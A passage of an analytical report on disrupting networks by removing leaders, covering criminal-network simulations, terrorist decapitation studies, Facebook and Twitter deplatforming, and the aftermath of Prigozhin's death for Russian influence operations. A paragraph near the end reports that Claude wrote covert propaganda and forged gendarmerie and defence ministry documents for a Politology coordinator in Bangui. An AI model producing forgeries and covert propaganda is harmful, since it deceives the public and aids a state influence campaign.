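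The gain in efficiency is the broker example on a larger scale, and it may come largely from the replacement rules. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) points out that shorter paths are expected when the rules connect people who used to be further apart and keep the network in one piece. Real criminals may fail to find a replacement or decide that looking for one is too dangerous.

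Bright, Greenhill and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, studied a network that made and sold synthetic drugs such as methamphetamine. They used a stricter rule, under which a replacement had to have the skill or resource needed to complete the supply chain. They compared five strategies with random removal, both with and without adaptation. Targeting by betweenness broke up the network in the fewest steps, and targeting people who held money came second. So allowing survivors to adapt does not always cancel the benefit of choosing targets well. The result may differ from the Dutch one because fewer people can replace a particular skill than can replace a contact.

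Van Elteren and colleagues built the most elaborate of these models. They used Dutch police intelligence gathered between 2009 and 2023 and dropped everyone whose role the police did not know, which left 295 people and 603 ties, or about four ties each. In the model, people keep making two decisions: whether to take part in crime and whom to know. Crime pays when a person's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, fill all the roles an operation needs. The payoff from taking part is

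b × A − c × N

where N is the number of complete crews the person could belong to, A is the number of those crews whose members are all active, b is the benefit of an active crew, and c is the cost of being visible to one more crew. Anyone who stays out gets nothing.

The researchers adjusted the model until its networks resembled the real one, which gave a ratio of c to b of 0.11. At that ratio, crime is worthwhile whenever more than about one in nine possible crews is active (A/N above 0.11). A handful of arrests will rarely push a busy network below that threshold. People in the model also choose erratically. At the fitted setting, they choose an option that is better by one point on the payoff scale only 52% of the time.

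Simulated arrests, which cut all of a person's ties, had mixed effects. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people with high betweenness worked better than other arrests and reduced both crime and the number of ties, but the effect faded. Arresting people based on their role sometimes reduced crime and sometimes increased it. In some runs crime rose while the number of ties fell, which would have made the network harder for police to see. The researchers call this "criminal opacity amplification".

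The researchers measured each run by its largest swing away from normal in either direction, which catches dangerous spikes well but overstates the typical effect. The model also doesn't let anyone new join to replace an arrested person. The police data show the network at only one point in time, not before and after arrests. The model's response to arrests therefore comes from its assumptions, although *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a University of Amsterdam press release on the study, describes the model as reproducing how real networks behave under pressure.

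Removing minor figures may sometimes disrupt a criminal network more than removing central ones. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users was effective in large attacks, but when an attack reached only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users deterred more buyers and sales. This closely resembles a mass account takedown, although the minor figures in a drug market are mostly customers, while those in an influence operation are staff or fake accounts.

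### What happened after real arrests

Simulations can't settle how people respond to an arrest, and police usually stop watching a group once they have broken it up. Operation Cicala, the Italian investigation behind the study by Catlin and colleagues, was an exception. In June 2009 one police force arrested the network's best-connected member, who also had the highest betweenness and whose haulage company carried drugs from Spain to Italy. Because the two forces involved had failed to coordinate, the other kept listening to his associates for another year.

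The network organized ten shipments in the 217 days before the arrest, completed one in the next 197 days, and organized three in the 197 days after that. Its rate of shipments fell to about a tenth of the earlier level and then recovered to about a third. The remaining members lost the arrested man's lorries and some of his suppliers, and switched to smuggling by car. The average number of ties per person fell from 4.6 to 3.2, the opposite of what the Dutch simulation of 2014 would suggest. Police ended the network in July 2010 by arresting most of its members.

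This is only one network, and police were also seizing its shipments, which cost it money. The listeners may also have missed deals by newcomers. Still, the case is direct evidence that losing a broker can cut output sharply for more than six months, about as long as the recovery time assumed in the running-time example.

Success against one group may not reduce the wider drug trade. Van Elteren and colleagues cite Operation Venetic, in which British, French and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in 2020 after breaking into an encrypted phone network. Within months, Dutch authorities reported huge cocaine seizures in Rotterdam, and British seizures reached record levels. The researchers take this as a sign that the trade recovered quickly. But seizures also rise when police search harder, so, like takedown counts, they can reflect more enforcement rather than more activity.

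### The heads of Mexican drug organizations

Starting in late 2006, Mexico's federal government tried to capture or kill the leaders of the main drug organizations. This is the largest field test of removing top leaders, and three studies published in 2015 examined what followed.

In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, Gabriela Calderón and colleagues compared municipalities where the government had removed a leader with places where it had not. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much violence changed in each set of places, and synthetic control, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected places whose earlier violence followed a similar path. Removing a leader increased both killings related to drug organizations and killings among the general population. Most of the increase in drug-related killings came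 within six months, while the increase among the general population lasted longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on the transport network.

Phillips, in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that removing leaders was associated with less violence in the short term and more in the long term. He attributes the later increase to new groups that emerge to fill the gap. The two studies disagree about the first months, possibly because they define leaders differently and compare different units, but neither gives much reason to expect a lasting drop in violence.

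Splintering is one likely reason for the violence. After Mexican marines killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva, the head of one organization, in December 2009, his brother and his chief enforcer fought each other for control, and parts of the organization broke away as separate groups.

Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* studies local crackdowns rather than the removal of leaders, but it has the cleanest design. Mayors from the PAN, the party that held the presidency, tended to support the federal campaign. Dell compared towns where the PAN had narrowly won an election with towns where it had narrowly lost, which should have been much alike otherwise. Drug-related killings rose substantially after the narrow wins. The evidence suggested that rival traffickers were trying to take territory from groups weakened by the crackdowns. Dell also modelled the roads to the US border to predict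 where traffickers would go when a crackdown made one route more expensive, and violence rose along the predicted detours.

These studies mainly measure violence, not the amount of drugs traded, and killings are easier to count than shipments. A war between successors can kill thousands while shipments fall, rise or stay the same. On this evidence, the Mexican campaign failed if its goal was to reduce violence, but the evidence does not show how much of the drug trade it stopped. The detours Dell found suggest that at least some of the trade moved elsewhere.

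The rise in killings is the part of the Mexican evidence that applies least to influence operations, because influence firms don't normally use violence against rivals. The evidence on splintering and detours is more applicable. Doppelganger has already splintered under pressure from platforms without losing a leader.

### Which lessons carry over to influence operations

Mike Lees, one of the researchers behind *The Paradox of Intervention*, argues that its lesson also applies to misinformation networks, though the study contains no data on them. A drug network can hide almost all its activity from everyone except its customers, whereas an influence operation has to publish, and accounts that hide from a platform also hide from readers. Adapting should therefore set back an influence operation more than it sets back traffickers, at least at the level of accounts.

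Removal did the most damage in the criminal cases where the target had something scarce. The Italian haulier had lorries and suppliers, and in the simulations by Bright and colleagues the holders of money were the second-best targets. Most of the work in an influence operation doesn't require scarce resources. Freelancers ran the French and Spanish network that Meta removed, account farms sell ready-made profiles, and AI models can write and translate. Access to a client and the client's money is scarcer, as is detailed knowledge of the target country's politics. An organizer who supplies these is worth removing, but one who mainly supervises people writing comments probably isn't, even if investigators can link that organizer to many people.

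The need for trust slows criminals down when they have to replace someone. A smuggler can't advertise for a partner or sue one who runs off with the money, so, as Cavallaro and colleagues note, replacements tend to be people who are socially close, often family and friends. A propaganda contractor can register a company, sign contracts and post job advertisements, and a state agency can simply appoint someone, so both should recover faster than a drug network. But a contractor that operates openly is vulnerable in ways a smuggling ring isn't. Employees who thought they had an ordinary marketing job may leave once a government sanctions the firm, and banks and suppliers may refuse to deal with it. Operations that hire through intermediaries are more like criminal networks. If the workers know only the person who pays them, removing that person could cut them all off, as removing the broker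 did in the example.

Whether anyone can take over the role matters as much as the skills it requires. In the example, the two contacts started working together. In Mexico, rival successors fought, and new groups appeared. A state service has deputies and a chain of command, so losing one officer should matter little. A private firm whose contracts depend on its founder's personal connections has no obvious heir, so it is probably the best case for going after an individual. Even then, the client remains, and a competitor may take the work. Two or three former employees could also start their own firms. That might leave more sellers of influence than before, and investigators would have to identify each new one from scratch.

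The evidence on criminal networks most consistently supports repeated disruption. One arrest cut the Italian network's shipments for months, but it took a second wave of arrests to stop them. Duijn and colleagues, whose simulations were otherwise discouraging, argued that repeated disruption forces a network to reorganize, which makes it more visible and helps police choose their next targets. They also found that intervention works better against a young network than an established one. Innes gave platforms similar advice.

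Governments will find this harder against influence operations. Police could arrest the rest of the Italian traffickers because they lived within reach, whereas a government that indicts an organizer abroad often has no way to follow up. Sanctions are better suited because they remain in force and officials can add names as a firm's people set up new companies. That only works if someone keeps tracking the successors, and platforms may be better placed to do so than the officials who write the lists, because platforms see the replacement accounts first.

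## Does removing leaders weaken terrorist and extremist groups?

When police capture a cartel boss, the money usually attracts a successor. Price (2012) argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that terrorist groups have more trouble replacing leaders because they are violent, clandestine and committed to a cause. People who risk death for a group need a leader who can inspire them. Leaders who fear informers and rivals avoid writing down how the group works, and some never train a deputy. A successor may also struggle to explain an ideology that the founder invented. If Price is right, killing or capturing a group's leader, known as leadership decapitation, could work against terrorists even though its use against cartels brought no lasting calm to Mexico. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and how far their results apply to influence operations depends on how much an organizer resembles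 a terrorist leader.

### Do groups outlive their leaders?

The political scientist Jenna Jordan's 2009 paper, *When Heads Roll*, was an early large comparison. It examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004 and concluded that the tactic is ineffective and often prolongs a group's life, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Of the groups that lost a leader, 53% fell apart, compared with 70% of those that did not (The Dish, *Cutting The Head Off The Snake*, 2011). The results were worse for older groups. Jordan also warned that groups that survive may become more lethal as younger, more radical leaders take over (Wilson Quarterly, 2010).

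Jordan was right to look at groups that kept their leaders, because many groups collapse without losing one. But the raw percentages probably make decapitation look less effective than it is. Governments rarely have time to find the leader of a group that falls apart in its first year, so that group is counted among those that kept their leaders. Suppose that 40 out of 100 groups collapse early on their own. Governments then remove the leaders of 30 of the other 60, and half of those 60 eventually collapse whether or not they lost a leader. Of the groups that lost a leader, 15 out of 30 (50%) collapsed. Of the rest, 55 out of 70 (79%) did. Decapitation had no effect in this example, but the percentages make it look as if it helped groups survive.

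Price avoided the problem by using a survival model to compare groups of the same age that had and had not lost a leader. He followed 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. To leave out most groups that had barely existed, he included only those that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or that a major state had listed as terrorist. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader had ended (71%), compared with 44 of the 76 that had not lost one (58%). These percentages show the reverse of Jordan's pattern even before any modelling.

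Price's model estimates that groups that lost a leader ended at 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of other groups (the hazard ratio), depending on how long the effect is assumed to last. If a group would otherwise have had a 5% chance of ending in a given year (an invented figure), losing its leader would raise that to between 17% and 29%.

Only about 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it. That is a fair point about the slow cases, but Price found a higher risk of a group ending even when he counted only the year of the loss. The bigger concern about that result is that a government may catch a leader because it is already close to destroying the group.

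Price tried to rule this out by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, because governments did not choose when those leaders died. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end, but he had few such cases and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Groups were also more likely to end after a leader resigned or was expelled by members, and these effects were not statistically distinguishable from the effect of killing or capturing a leader. He suggests that governments could therefore weaken a group by shaming its leader or provoking a split. However, leaders may tend to resign from groups that are already failing.

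### Successful and failed attempts

Governments often target leaders at turning points, when the government is already more likely to win or lose, so comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that didn't can mislead. To avoid this problem, Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, US agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill.

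Johnston found 118 attempts to remove the top leaders of insurgencies, from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Only 46 of them (39%) succeeded. In years when an attempt succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when attempts failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These differences are large, since the chance of a campaign ending in any given year was only about 9%. In a separate analysis, failed attempts had almost no effect on whether campaigns ended, so there was little sign that they backfired.

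The evidence on violence is less solid. In Johnston's simplest models, neither deaths nor attacks fell significantly after a successful attempt to remove a leader, but both fell once he accounted for the region and the method of attack.

Whether an attempt succeeds may not be pure luck. Raids removed the leader 64% of the time and bombs 29%, and a government that can raid a leader's compound is probably stronger than one that has to plant a bomb. Johnston's models control for the method, but they can't control for informers. He points out that a group's own members often supply the intelligence, and a group that is falling apart probably has more members willing to talk. Some of the apparent benefit of a successful attempt may therefore come from the group's existing weakness.

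### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Cases | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 paper | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Groups that kept their leaders | Collapse of the group | 53% collapsed, against 70% of the others |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Groups of the same age that had not lost a leader | Time until the group ended | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
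| Johnston | 118 attempts, 1975–2003 | Attempts that failed | End of the campaign, or government victory, in the same year | 27 and 32 percentage points more likely |

Part of the dispute is about how quickly decapitation has to work. According to Price, Jordan tested whether a group survived for more than two years after losing its leader. He considered this too strict, and compared it to judging chemotherapy by its side effects in the first weeks. His own finding that only 30% of groups that lost a leader ended within two years fits her pessimism about quick results. They disagree mainly about how to interpret the collapses that came later.

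Johnston and Jordan also studied different outcomes. An insurgent campaign can end while the organization survives, so both sets of results could be true. Johnston included insurgents whether or not they attacked civilians, whereas most terrorism datasets include only groups that do. Jordan adds that many leaders killed or captured after 2003, when Johnston's data stop, led groups that neither ended nor weakened much. *Decapitation Nation*, a review article, describes the past findings as disputed and calls for a new method.

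### Age, size, bureaucracy and popular support

Price and Jordan agree that decapitation works better against young groups. In one version of Price's model, the hazard ratio for a group of age t, in years, is

e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

This gives about 8.8 for a group in its first year, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price concluded that beyond about twenty years the loss of a leader may make no difference, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain by then to rule that out. Jordan also put the threshold at about twenty years. Johnston found larger effects in older campaigns, but he divided campaigns only at ten years, and Jordan suspects a finer division would have changed the result.

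Price expected small groups to be more vulnerable to losing a leader because they would have fewer resources to absorb the loss, but after he controlled for other factors, groups of different sizes fared about the same. The three researchers' findings on ideology conflict. Price found that religious groups were especially vulnerable to losing a leader, while Jordan had found them resilient. Johnston found no clear difference between communist or separatist insurgencies and other insurgencies.

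Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, examines more than 1,000 incidents against 180 groups to try to explain why some groups survive. According to Tankel's summary in *No Silver Bullets*, Jordan argues that groups survive if they have a bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that does not depend on the leader, because these give them a steady supply of members and help. When a group has popular support, killing one of its leading figures can also provoke retaliation. After the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, four retaliatory bus bombings killed more than 50 people.

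Shining Path and the Islamic State show how much it matters whether a group prepares for the loss of its leader. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path insurgency in Peru, feared a coup and prepared nobody to take over. His capture in 1992 crippled the group. The Islamic State did plan for succession, according to Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the movement who took part in a roundtable on Jordan's book. After American forces killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006, the group set rules for choosing successors and attached authority to the office instead of the person. It replaced a controversial foreigner with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat. When it lost another leader in 2019, it announced a successor without revealing his real name, and none of its provinces abroad broke away.

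Whiteside also found a serious flaw in the book's attack figures. Jordan, relying on a standard terrorism database, credited the Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda, the Islamic State's predecessor, with five attacks in 2006. Whiteside had collected 1,104 statements the movement issued that year, and over 90% of them claimed at least one attack. Researchers using Jordan's figure might have thought the group was nearly finished when the US military was close to abandoning a province to it.

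Another participant, Megan Stewart, thinks the features Jordan identified are what make a group an insurgency. If so, the book may show that insurgencies survive decapitation better than small terrorist groups do, which would help explain why results depend on which groups a study includes. It would also mean that a group's prospects depend more on those features than on whether it uses terrorism.

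### Removing hate organizations from Facebook

The closest online parallel is the removal of extremist organizations from social media. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six times when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. Both worked for Meta, so they could see what users read as well as what they posted, which outside researchers rarely can.

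Thomas and Wahedi studied the organizations' audiences, meaning people who had interacted with the removed members or viewed more than four of their posts in the month before. They sampled 10% of each audience and followed 26,359 people day by day for 44 days. The removals happened on different dates, so they could compare audiences whose organization had been removed with audiences whose organization was still on Facebook. They needed this comparison because views of hateful content jumped in every audience when the George Floyd protests began. They argue that the removal dates depended on when investigators had enough evidence, not on what the audiences were doing.

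After a removal, the average audience member saw about 10% less hateful content, a drop of nearly half a piece from the usual 4.9 a day. Part of the drop was in hateful content from people who had not been removed. Audience members also interacted with each other less. The effect on what they wrote was weaker, as they posted slightly less hateful content but its share of their posts didn't change.

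The people who had seen the most of the organization's content, however, initially reacted by viewing and posting more hateful content and interacting more with the rest of the audience. To find out whether this lasted, the researchers added comparison groups of similar Facebook users and extended the data to 73 days. Within two months, even the most exposed users were viewing and posting less hateful content than they otherwise would have.

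Thomas and Wahedi think that removing everyone at once helps because returning members can't find each other without a surviving account to guide them. When old accounts do survive, they can promote the new ones, as happened in the Turkish network that Merhi and colleagues studied. This explanation is plausible, but the Facebook study did not compare sudden with gradual removal.

The results also cover only six removals, come from two Meta employees and rely on Facebook's own hate speech classifier. The initial reaction among the closest followers disappeared in one of the alternative models. The researchers could not see whether people were reading the same material on another platform.

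*Subdued but Unbroken* (Zhong and Zhang, 2025) found a much weaker effect after Twitter removed 133 accounts linked to the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, in August 2018. Zhong and Zhang analysed more than 12 million tweets by about 9,700 followers over two years. They used the trend before the ban to predict what would have happened without it, and measured whether followers still used the same hashtags, shared the same kinds of links and retweeted each other. The group's cohesion remained largely intact, and its followers may have started looking for contacts elsewhere.

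The two studies' results can be reconciled because they measured different audiences. Zhong and Zhang's users had chosen to follow the group, while many in the Facebook audiences had only come across a group's posts, and the people who had seen the least improved the most. Removing the core seems to protect casual readers more than it breaks up committed ones. The Twitter study may also have missed some of the most committed followers, because it had to exclude 16,289 whose accounts were private or later suspended. It also had no comparison group, so other events in the following year could have hidden an effect.

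### Where banned users and their audiences go

Extremists who lose one platform often move to another. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) tracked users who opened accounts on Gettr, a Twitter clone launched in July 2021. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who were still on both sites. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, versus 10% of those who could still use Twitter. The banned users also stayed on Gettr longer.

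But these figures leave out banned users who gave up or went elsewhere, so we can't tell from them how many people a ban silences. They do show that determined users will rebuild on a smaller site. Few ordinary users were as committed, and only about 4% of Gettr's unverified accounts were active on any given day. Of the users who still had Twitter accounts, 69% were active there daily. Banned users had moved to a site where they could reach fewer people, nearly all of whom agreed with them.

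Public attention to banned people falls, too. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, using influencers whom platforms banned later for comparison. It measured attention by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which reflect interest in a person wherever that person now posts. After 12 months, a ban had cut Google searches by an estimated 63% and Wikipedia views by an estimated 43%. Temporary bans also reduced attention, which suggests that even an interruption can shrink someone's audience.

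The benefits seem less certain when a whole community loses its platform. After Google, Apple and Amazon stopped supporting the social network Parler in January 2021, its users became more active on other fringe sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* reports no significant fall in their total activity on such sites. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, lost many casual users during a sustained campaign against it, but Zhong and Zhang note that its core members stayed and the community re-formed elsewhere.

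Coordinated action may work better. In November 2019, Europol, the EU's police agency, worked with the messaging service Telegram to remove Islamic State channels. Thomas and Wahedi cite a 2021 study of jihadists on Telegram, among other research, as evidence that removals can shrink such communities. Telegram had become one of the movement's main bases, so its members had no equally good place to go. Most influence operations, however, already have accounts on several platforms.

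### What carries over to influence operations

The online evidence is mostly about account takedowns. When Facebook removed a hate organization's leadership, it closed the accounts that supplied the content and held the audience together, without arresting or sanctioning anyone. In an influence operation, the equivalent would be the personas that write the posts and the accounts that direct people to those posts, not the manager who pays the staff. The Facebook study therefore supports removing an operation's central accounts all at once, but offers little support for going after the organizer. Even the case for removing accounts needs some caution, because extremists may want to return as themselves to a community they belong to, while a paid operator can abandon one invented persona and start another.

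Horta Ribeiro's results probably apply best to operations that depend on real people. Fans can't easily replace a particular commentator, so a foreign client could lose an audience if an influencer working for it is banned. Banning a minor fake persona would probably matter less, because people don't search for it by name.

The decapitation studies apply more directly to organizers, but only where the leader matters to the organization and is hard to replace, the two conditions Price sets. A typical influence firm meets neither condition very well. Its staff work for wages, so its manager has to win contracts and organize the work, not inspire anyone to risk death. Price thinks for-profit organizations replace their leaders more easily, and he uses this to explain why killing cartel bosses failed. On his theory, removing an influence firm's manager should usually achieve less than removing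 a terrorist leader.

State agencies fit Price's model even less well. He argues that terrorist leaders are powerful partly because they answer to no superior, but he makes an exception for groups with state sponsors. Intelligence officers do have superiors, and their agencies have the written procedures and clear succession that protected the Islamic State.

The comparison with terrorist groups is closer for two kinds of influence operation. One is a movement of volunteers who believe in the cause and follow a particular person. The other is a firm built on its founder's personal connections, especially if the founder also keeps payment arrangements and passwords secret, as a terrorist leader might. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed Russia's Internet Research Agency and died in 2023, had both money and personal connections to the Kremlin, a combination that would be hard to find in a hired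 successor.

Even if an organizer is hard to replace, the client may hire another firm. Price measured whether a group ceased to exist, which is a reasonable test for terrorists who choose their own goals. Johnston asked whether the campaign ended, which is a better test for influence operations. Answering that requires following the client's messages after the firm is gone, including any that reappear on another contractor's accounts.

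If the finding about age carries over to influence operations, governments should act against an organizer in the first few years, before the firm has trained deputies and found several clients. But investigators need time to identify the organizer and gather enough evidence to name them publicly, and by then the firm may no longer depend on that person.

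## What happened when the organizers of Russian influence operations were hit?

Few influence operations have lost their organizer or funder, and the two best-documented attempts to hit one had Russian targets. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who financed the Internet Research Agency, lost his media companies, the Kremlin's protection and, in August 2023, his life. Together, these losses were greater than any a foreign government could have imposed. The Social Design Agency, the contractor behind the Doppelganger campaign of cloned news sites, was hit less hard. Western governments have sanctioned it repeatedly since 2023, but it still works for the Kremlin.

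Disrupting an organizer can interrupt the work, lower its quality, shift it to someone else, or scare people out of doing it, and any of these can happen without the others. In both cases, the effects of the disruption are hard to isolate because platforms kept closing accounts throughout and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Much of what outsiders know also comes from leaked files in which staff describe their achievements to the people who pay them, and may exaggerate.

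### The charges and the blackout of 2018

Prigozhin, whose catering company organized banquets for Vladimir Putin, also controlled the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, according to US prosecutors. The agency's employees posed as Americans online. In February 2018 Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, indicted 13 Russians and three organizations, including Prigozhin and the agency. On 6 November, the day of the midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut off the agency's internet access, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Disrupted Russian Trolls on Day of November Election* (2019), which relays a Washington Post story based on unnamed officials.

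This is the sharpest interruption in either case, but also the worst measured. The officials did not publish a count of the agency's posts before, during and after the outage. Cutting an office's connection leaves its accounts open, so employees could have kept posting from their phones. Innes valued even a short silence at a sensitive moment, but outsiders cannot check how much the agency's posting fell.

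The longer-term evidence is also hard to interpret. Nimmo's ratings of the agency fell between 2016 and 2019, possibly because of the events of 2018, but Facebook and Twitter were also closing its accounts in those years, and journalists had learned what to look for.

Deterrence is easier to judge, because people linked to the agency continued their operations. After the indictments, researchers at Oxford University and the analysis firm Graphika reported to the Senate that the agency was still trying to manipulate American politics. *Life After Death?* (Wahlstrom, Mainor and Kapellmann Zafra, 2024), a review for Google's security company Mandiant, describes two fake news sites from 2020 that also had links to the agency. Peace Data aimed at left-leaning Americans and paid real writers who did not know whom they were working for. It announced that it was closing soon after Meta exposed it.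 The other site, the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC), aimed at the right. Its operators kept using the same social media accounts after several public exposures, which suggests they had little fear of prosecution.

### The mutiny and its aftermath

On 23 June 2023 Prigozhin's mercenary company, the Wagner Group, mutinied and set out for Moscow, but the mutiny collapsed almost at once. A week after it began, Prigozhin announced that he was dissolving his media group, Patriot. He died on 23 August when his plane crashed in Russia.

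*What Next for Wagner's Information Operations?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, draws partly on a source inside the influence team. It reports that the staff stopped work for 24 hours after the mutiny and then carried on. After Prigozhin's death, the teams in Africa kept most of their campaigns going, but more slowly and with less money. Even Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic on which Wagner relied heavily, had to cut back.

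The teams in Russia suffered far more. Most of them closed, suspended work or were taken over by others. According to RUSI's source, the authorities detained most of the staff who worked on VK, a Russian social network. The telecommunications ministry also told broadcasters to stop cooperating with Wagner.

The Kremlin itself moved against these organizers, which limits the lessons for anyone else. It could arrest the staff and cut off the money, and it had good reason to spare the parts it still found useful. Wahlstrom and colleagues reviewed three campaigns and think the Russian authorities knew about them and could have stopped at least the work done from Russia. The researchers compared the campaigns before and after Prigozhin's fall and found sharply different results.

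| Campaign | Who ran it | Activity before the mutiny | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEBC, aimed at right-leaning Americans | People linked to the Internet Research Agency, covertly | Low, as usual between elections | Roughly unchanged |
| Cyber Front Z, which promoted the war in Ukraine | A nominally independent Russian organization | Growing, with job advertisements for people to post comments | Sharply curtailed: events stopped and its Telegram channel posted less |
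| GPCI, aimed at countries in Africa's Sahel region | A marketing consultancy in Togo with reported financial ties to Prigozhin | Active | Growing, with new websites and accounts by August 2023 |

Cyber Front Z depended most visibly on Prigozhin. In the spring he had announced its new head and told her to register the group as a public organization, which she did only weeks before the mutiny. The consultancy in Togo had its own local management, was outside the reach of Russian police and may have had other reasons to publish the same messages. The damage therefore seems to have been greatest where the organizer was closest to the operation. That reading is reasonable, but it rests on three cases, and Wahlstrom and colleagues say they cannot see enough to explain the differences.

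NAEBC's unchanged activity does not show whether its operators could still have run a full campaign. They usually become active shortly before American elections, and the review came out in March 2024, months before the next one, so it compared one quiet period with another. Mandiant also mostly tracked campaigns aimed at foreigners. If the Kremlin concentrated on shutting down Prigozhin's domestic propaganda, as the review suggests it may have, the overall damage was greater than the three campaigns indicate.

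After Prigozhin's death, Google's analysts saw no significant activity on the company's platforms from the Internet Research Agency or other groups linked to him. But Google had also taken more than 400 enforcement actions against the agency's campaigns during 2023. The enforcement, the death or both could explain the lack of activity, and some operators may have moved to alternative platforms, where NAEBC accounts were still posting. This would have been the best direct comparison of the two approaches if the death and the enforcement had not happened in the same year.

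### A new funder within four months

Prigozhin's money and connections turned out to be replaceable, because the new funder was part of the Russian state.

The evidence comes from 1,431 leaked pages from the network that ran Prigozhin's African campaigns. Outsiders call it Politology, and its staff call it the Company. INPACT's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026), by investigators who track Wagner, traces how the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took control of the network at the end of 2023. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) gives more precise dates. On 15 December the SVR arranged a meeting with Politology's head about a secret way to fund the network, and five days later two front companies signed a contract to move the money.

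That was 119 days after the plane crash. If we pessimistically assume that Politology did nothing in that time, it would have lost about 3% of the ten years since Prigozhin entered the media business in 2013. That is less than the 5% that the hypothetical operation in the running-time example loses to constant account takedowns. The actual loss could be smaller, since the African teams never stopped, or larger, if they needed many more months to recover their old pace.

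By May 2024 Politology had 98 people working for it. It spent roughly $750,000 a month that year, mostly in cash. In August it paid about $340,000 to place 516 articles, posts and videos, or around $660 each. It opened an office in Bolivia in July and targeted 34 countries in Africa and Latin America.

The network's management hardly changed. The two men in charge of operations had worked for it since 2018, and at least 17 of the 60 agents whom Layan and colleagues identified had worked for Prigozhin. The strategy in a paper probably written in August 2023, while Prigozhin was still alive, already relied on help from the SVR. As in the example of the broker between two groups, the people Prigozhin had connected could deal with each other directly after his death.

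RUSI's source gave a different account. As late as July 2024, a member of the information team said it was still hoping for government work, and RUSI knew of no official plan to take the team away from Wagner. The source may have belonged to a part of the network that the SVR had not taken over, or may not have wanted to reveal the new funder. The leaked budgets, rent invoices and plane tickets are better evidence, and outside experts helped authenticate the files. RUSI also reports that Wagner had offered its social media services to China and some Arab states, apparently without success, so at least some staff were looking for another client.

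Layan and colleagues argue that the propaganda machine sped up under the SVR. It certainly spread to new countries, but they give no comparable budget from Prigozhin's time, so we cannot check whether it does more in total than before. The SVR also inherited only part of Prigozhin's empire. According to Avrahami's *500 mercenaries, $400M* (2026), his son Pavel now controls a network of gold, arms and drug businesses in Africa and has an uneasy relationship with the Kremlin.

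American sanctions had less visible effect than Prigozhin's death. The US State Department sanctioned Politology in January 2023 for acting on his behalf. A year later the network was still paying rent at the St Petersburg address that the US Treasury had linked to it. The sanctions may have made payments more awkward, since Politology promised the SVR to take measures to keep funds from being frozen, but both sides also worried about attracting Russian regulators' attention.

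### The same radio station, three years later

Radio Lengo Songo allows a rough before-and-after comparison of a single outlet. Wagner created the station in 2017, and it had to cut back in 2023 because it lost funding. By 2026 a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Anthropic's AI model Claude to run a daily content operation through the station. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies the user as probably Politology's local media coordinator.

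The coordinator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that read like the work of a Central African journalist. The material mostly favoured Wagner and the government and was hostile to France and the opposition. The coordinator also used Claude to produce staff contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, a scoring system for articles and recommendations on whom to dismiss. Claude also forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. It refused a request to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, and the coordinator used anonymous sources instead.

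Anthropic rated the operation Category Four on the Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the content daily and other local media carried it. That makes it hard to argue that Prigozhin's death did lasting damage to this part of his network. But nobody has published the station's output for 2022 and 2026, so the recovery may be incomplete. The heavy use of an AI model could also be a way of coping with a smaller staff.

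The discovery also shows how investigating an organizer can make account bans more effective. INPACT obtained invoices for ordinary ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, at a little over €20 a month each, and linked them to Politology's coordinator in the country. One was in the name of a French embassy employee whom Politology-linked media had smeared. According to INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), OpenAI then connected the subscriptions to a wider group of accounts, used mainly for translation and press summaries, and suspended them. Anthropic found its own case after a tip from INPACT. Requests to translate or summarize news rarely look suspicious by themselves, so if the companies hadn't known who was asking, they might have taken much longer to notice them.

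### Arrests, leaks and "Dark Clark"

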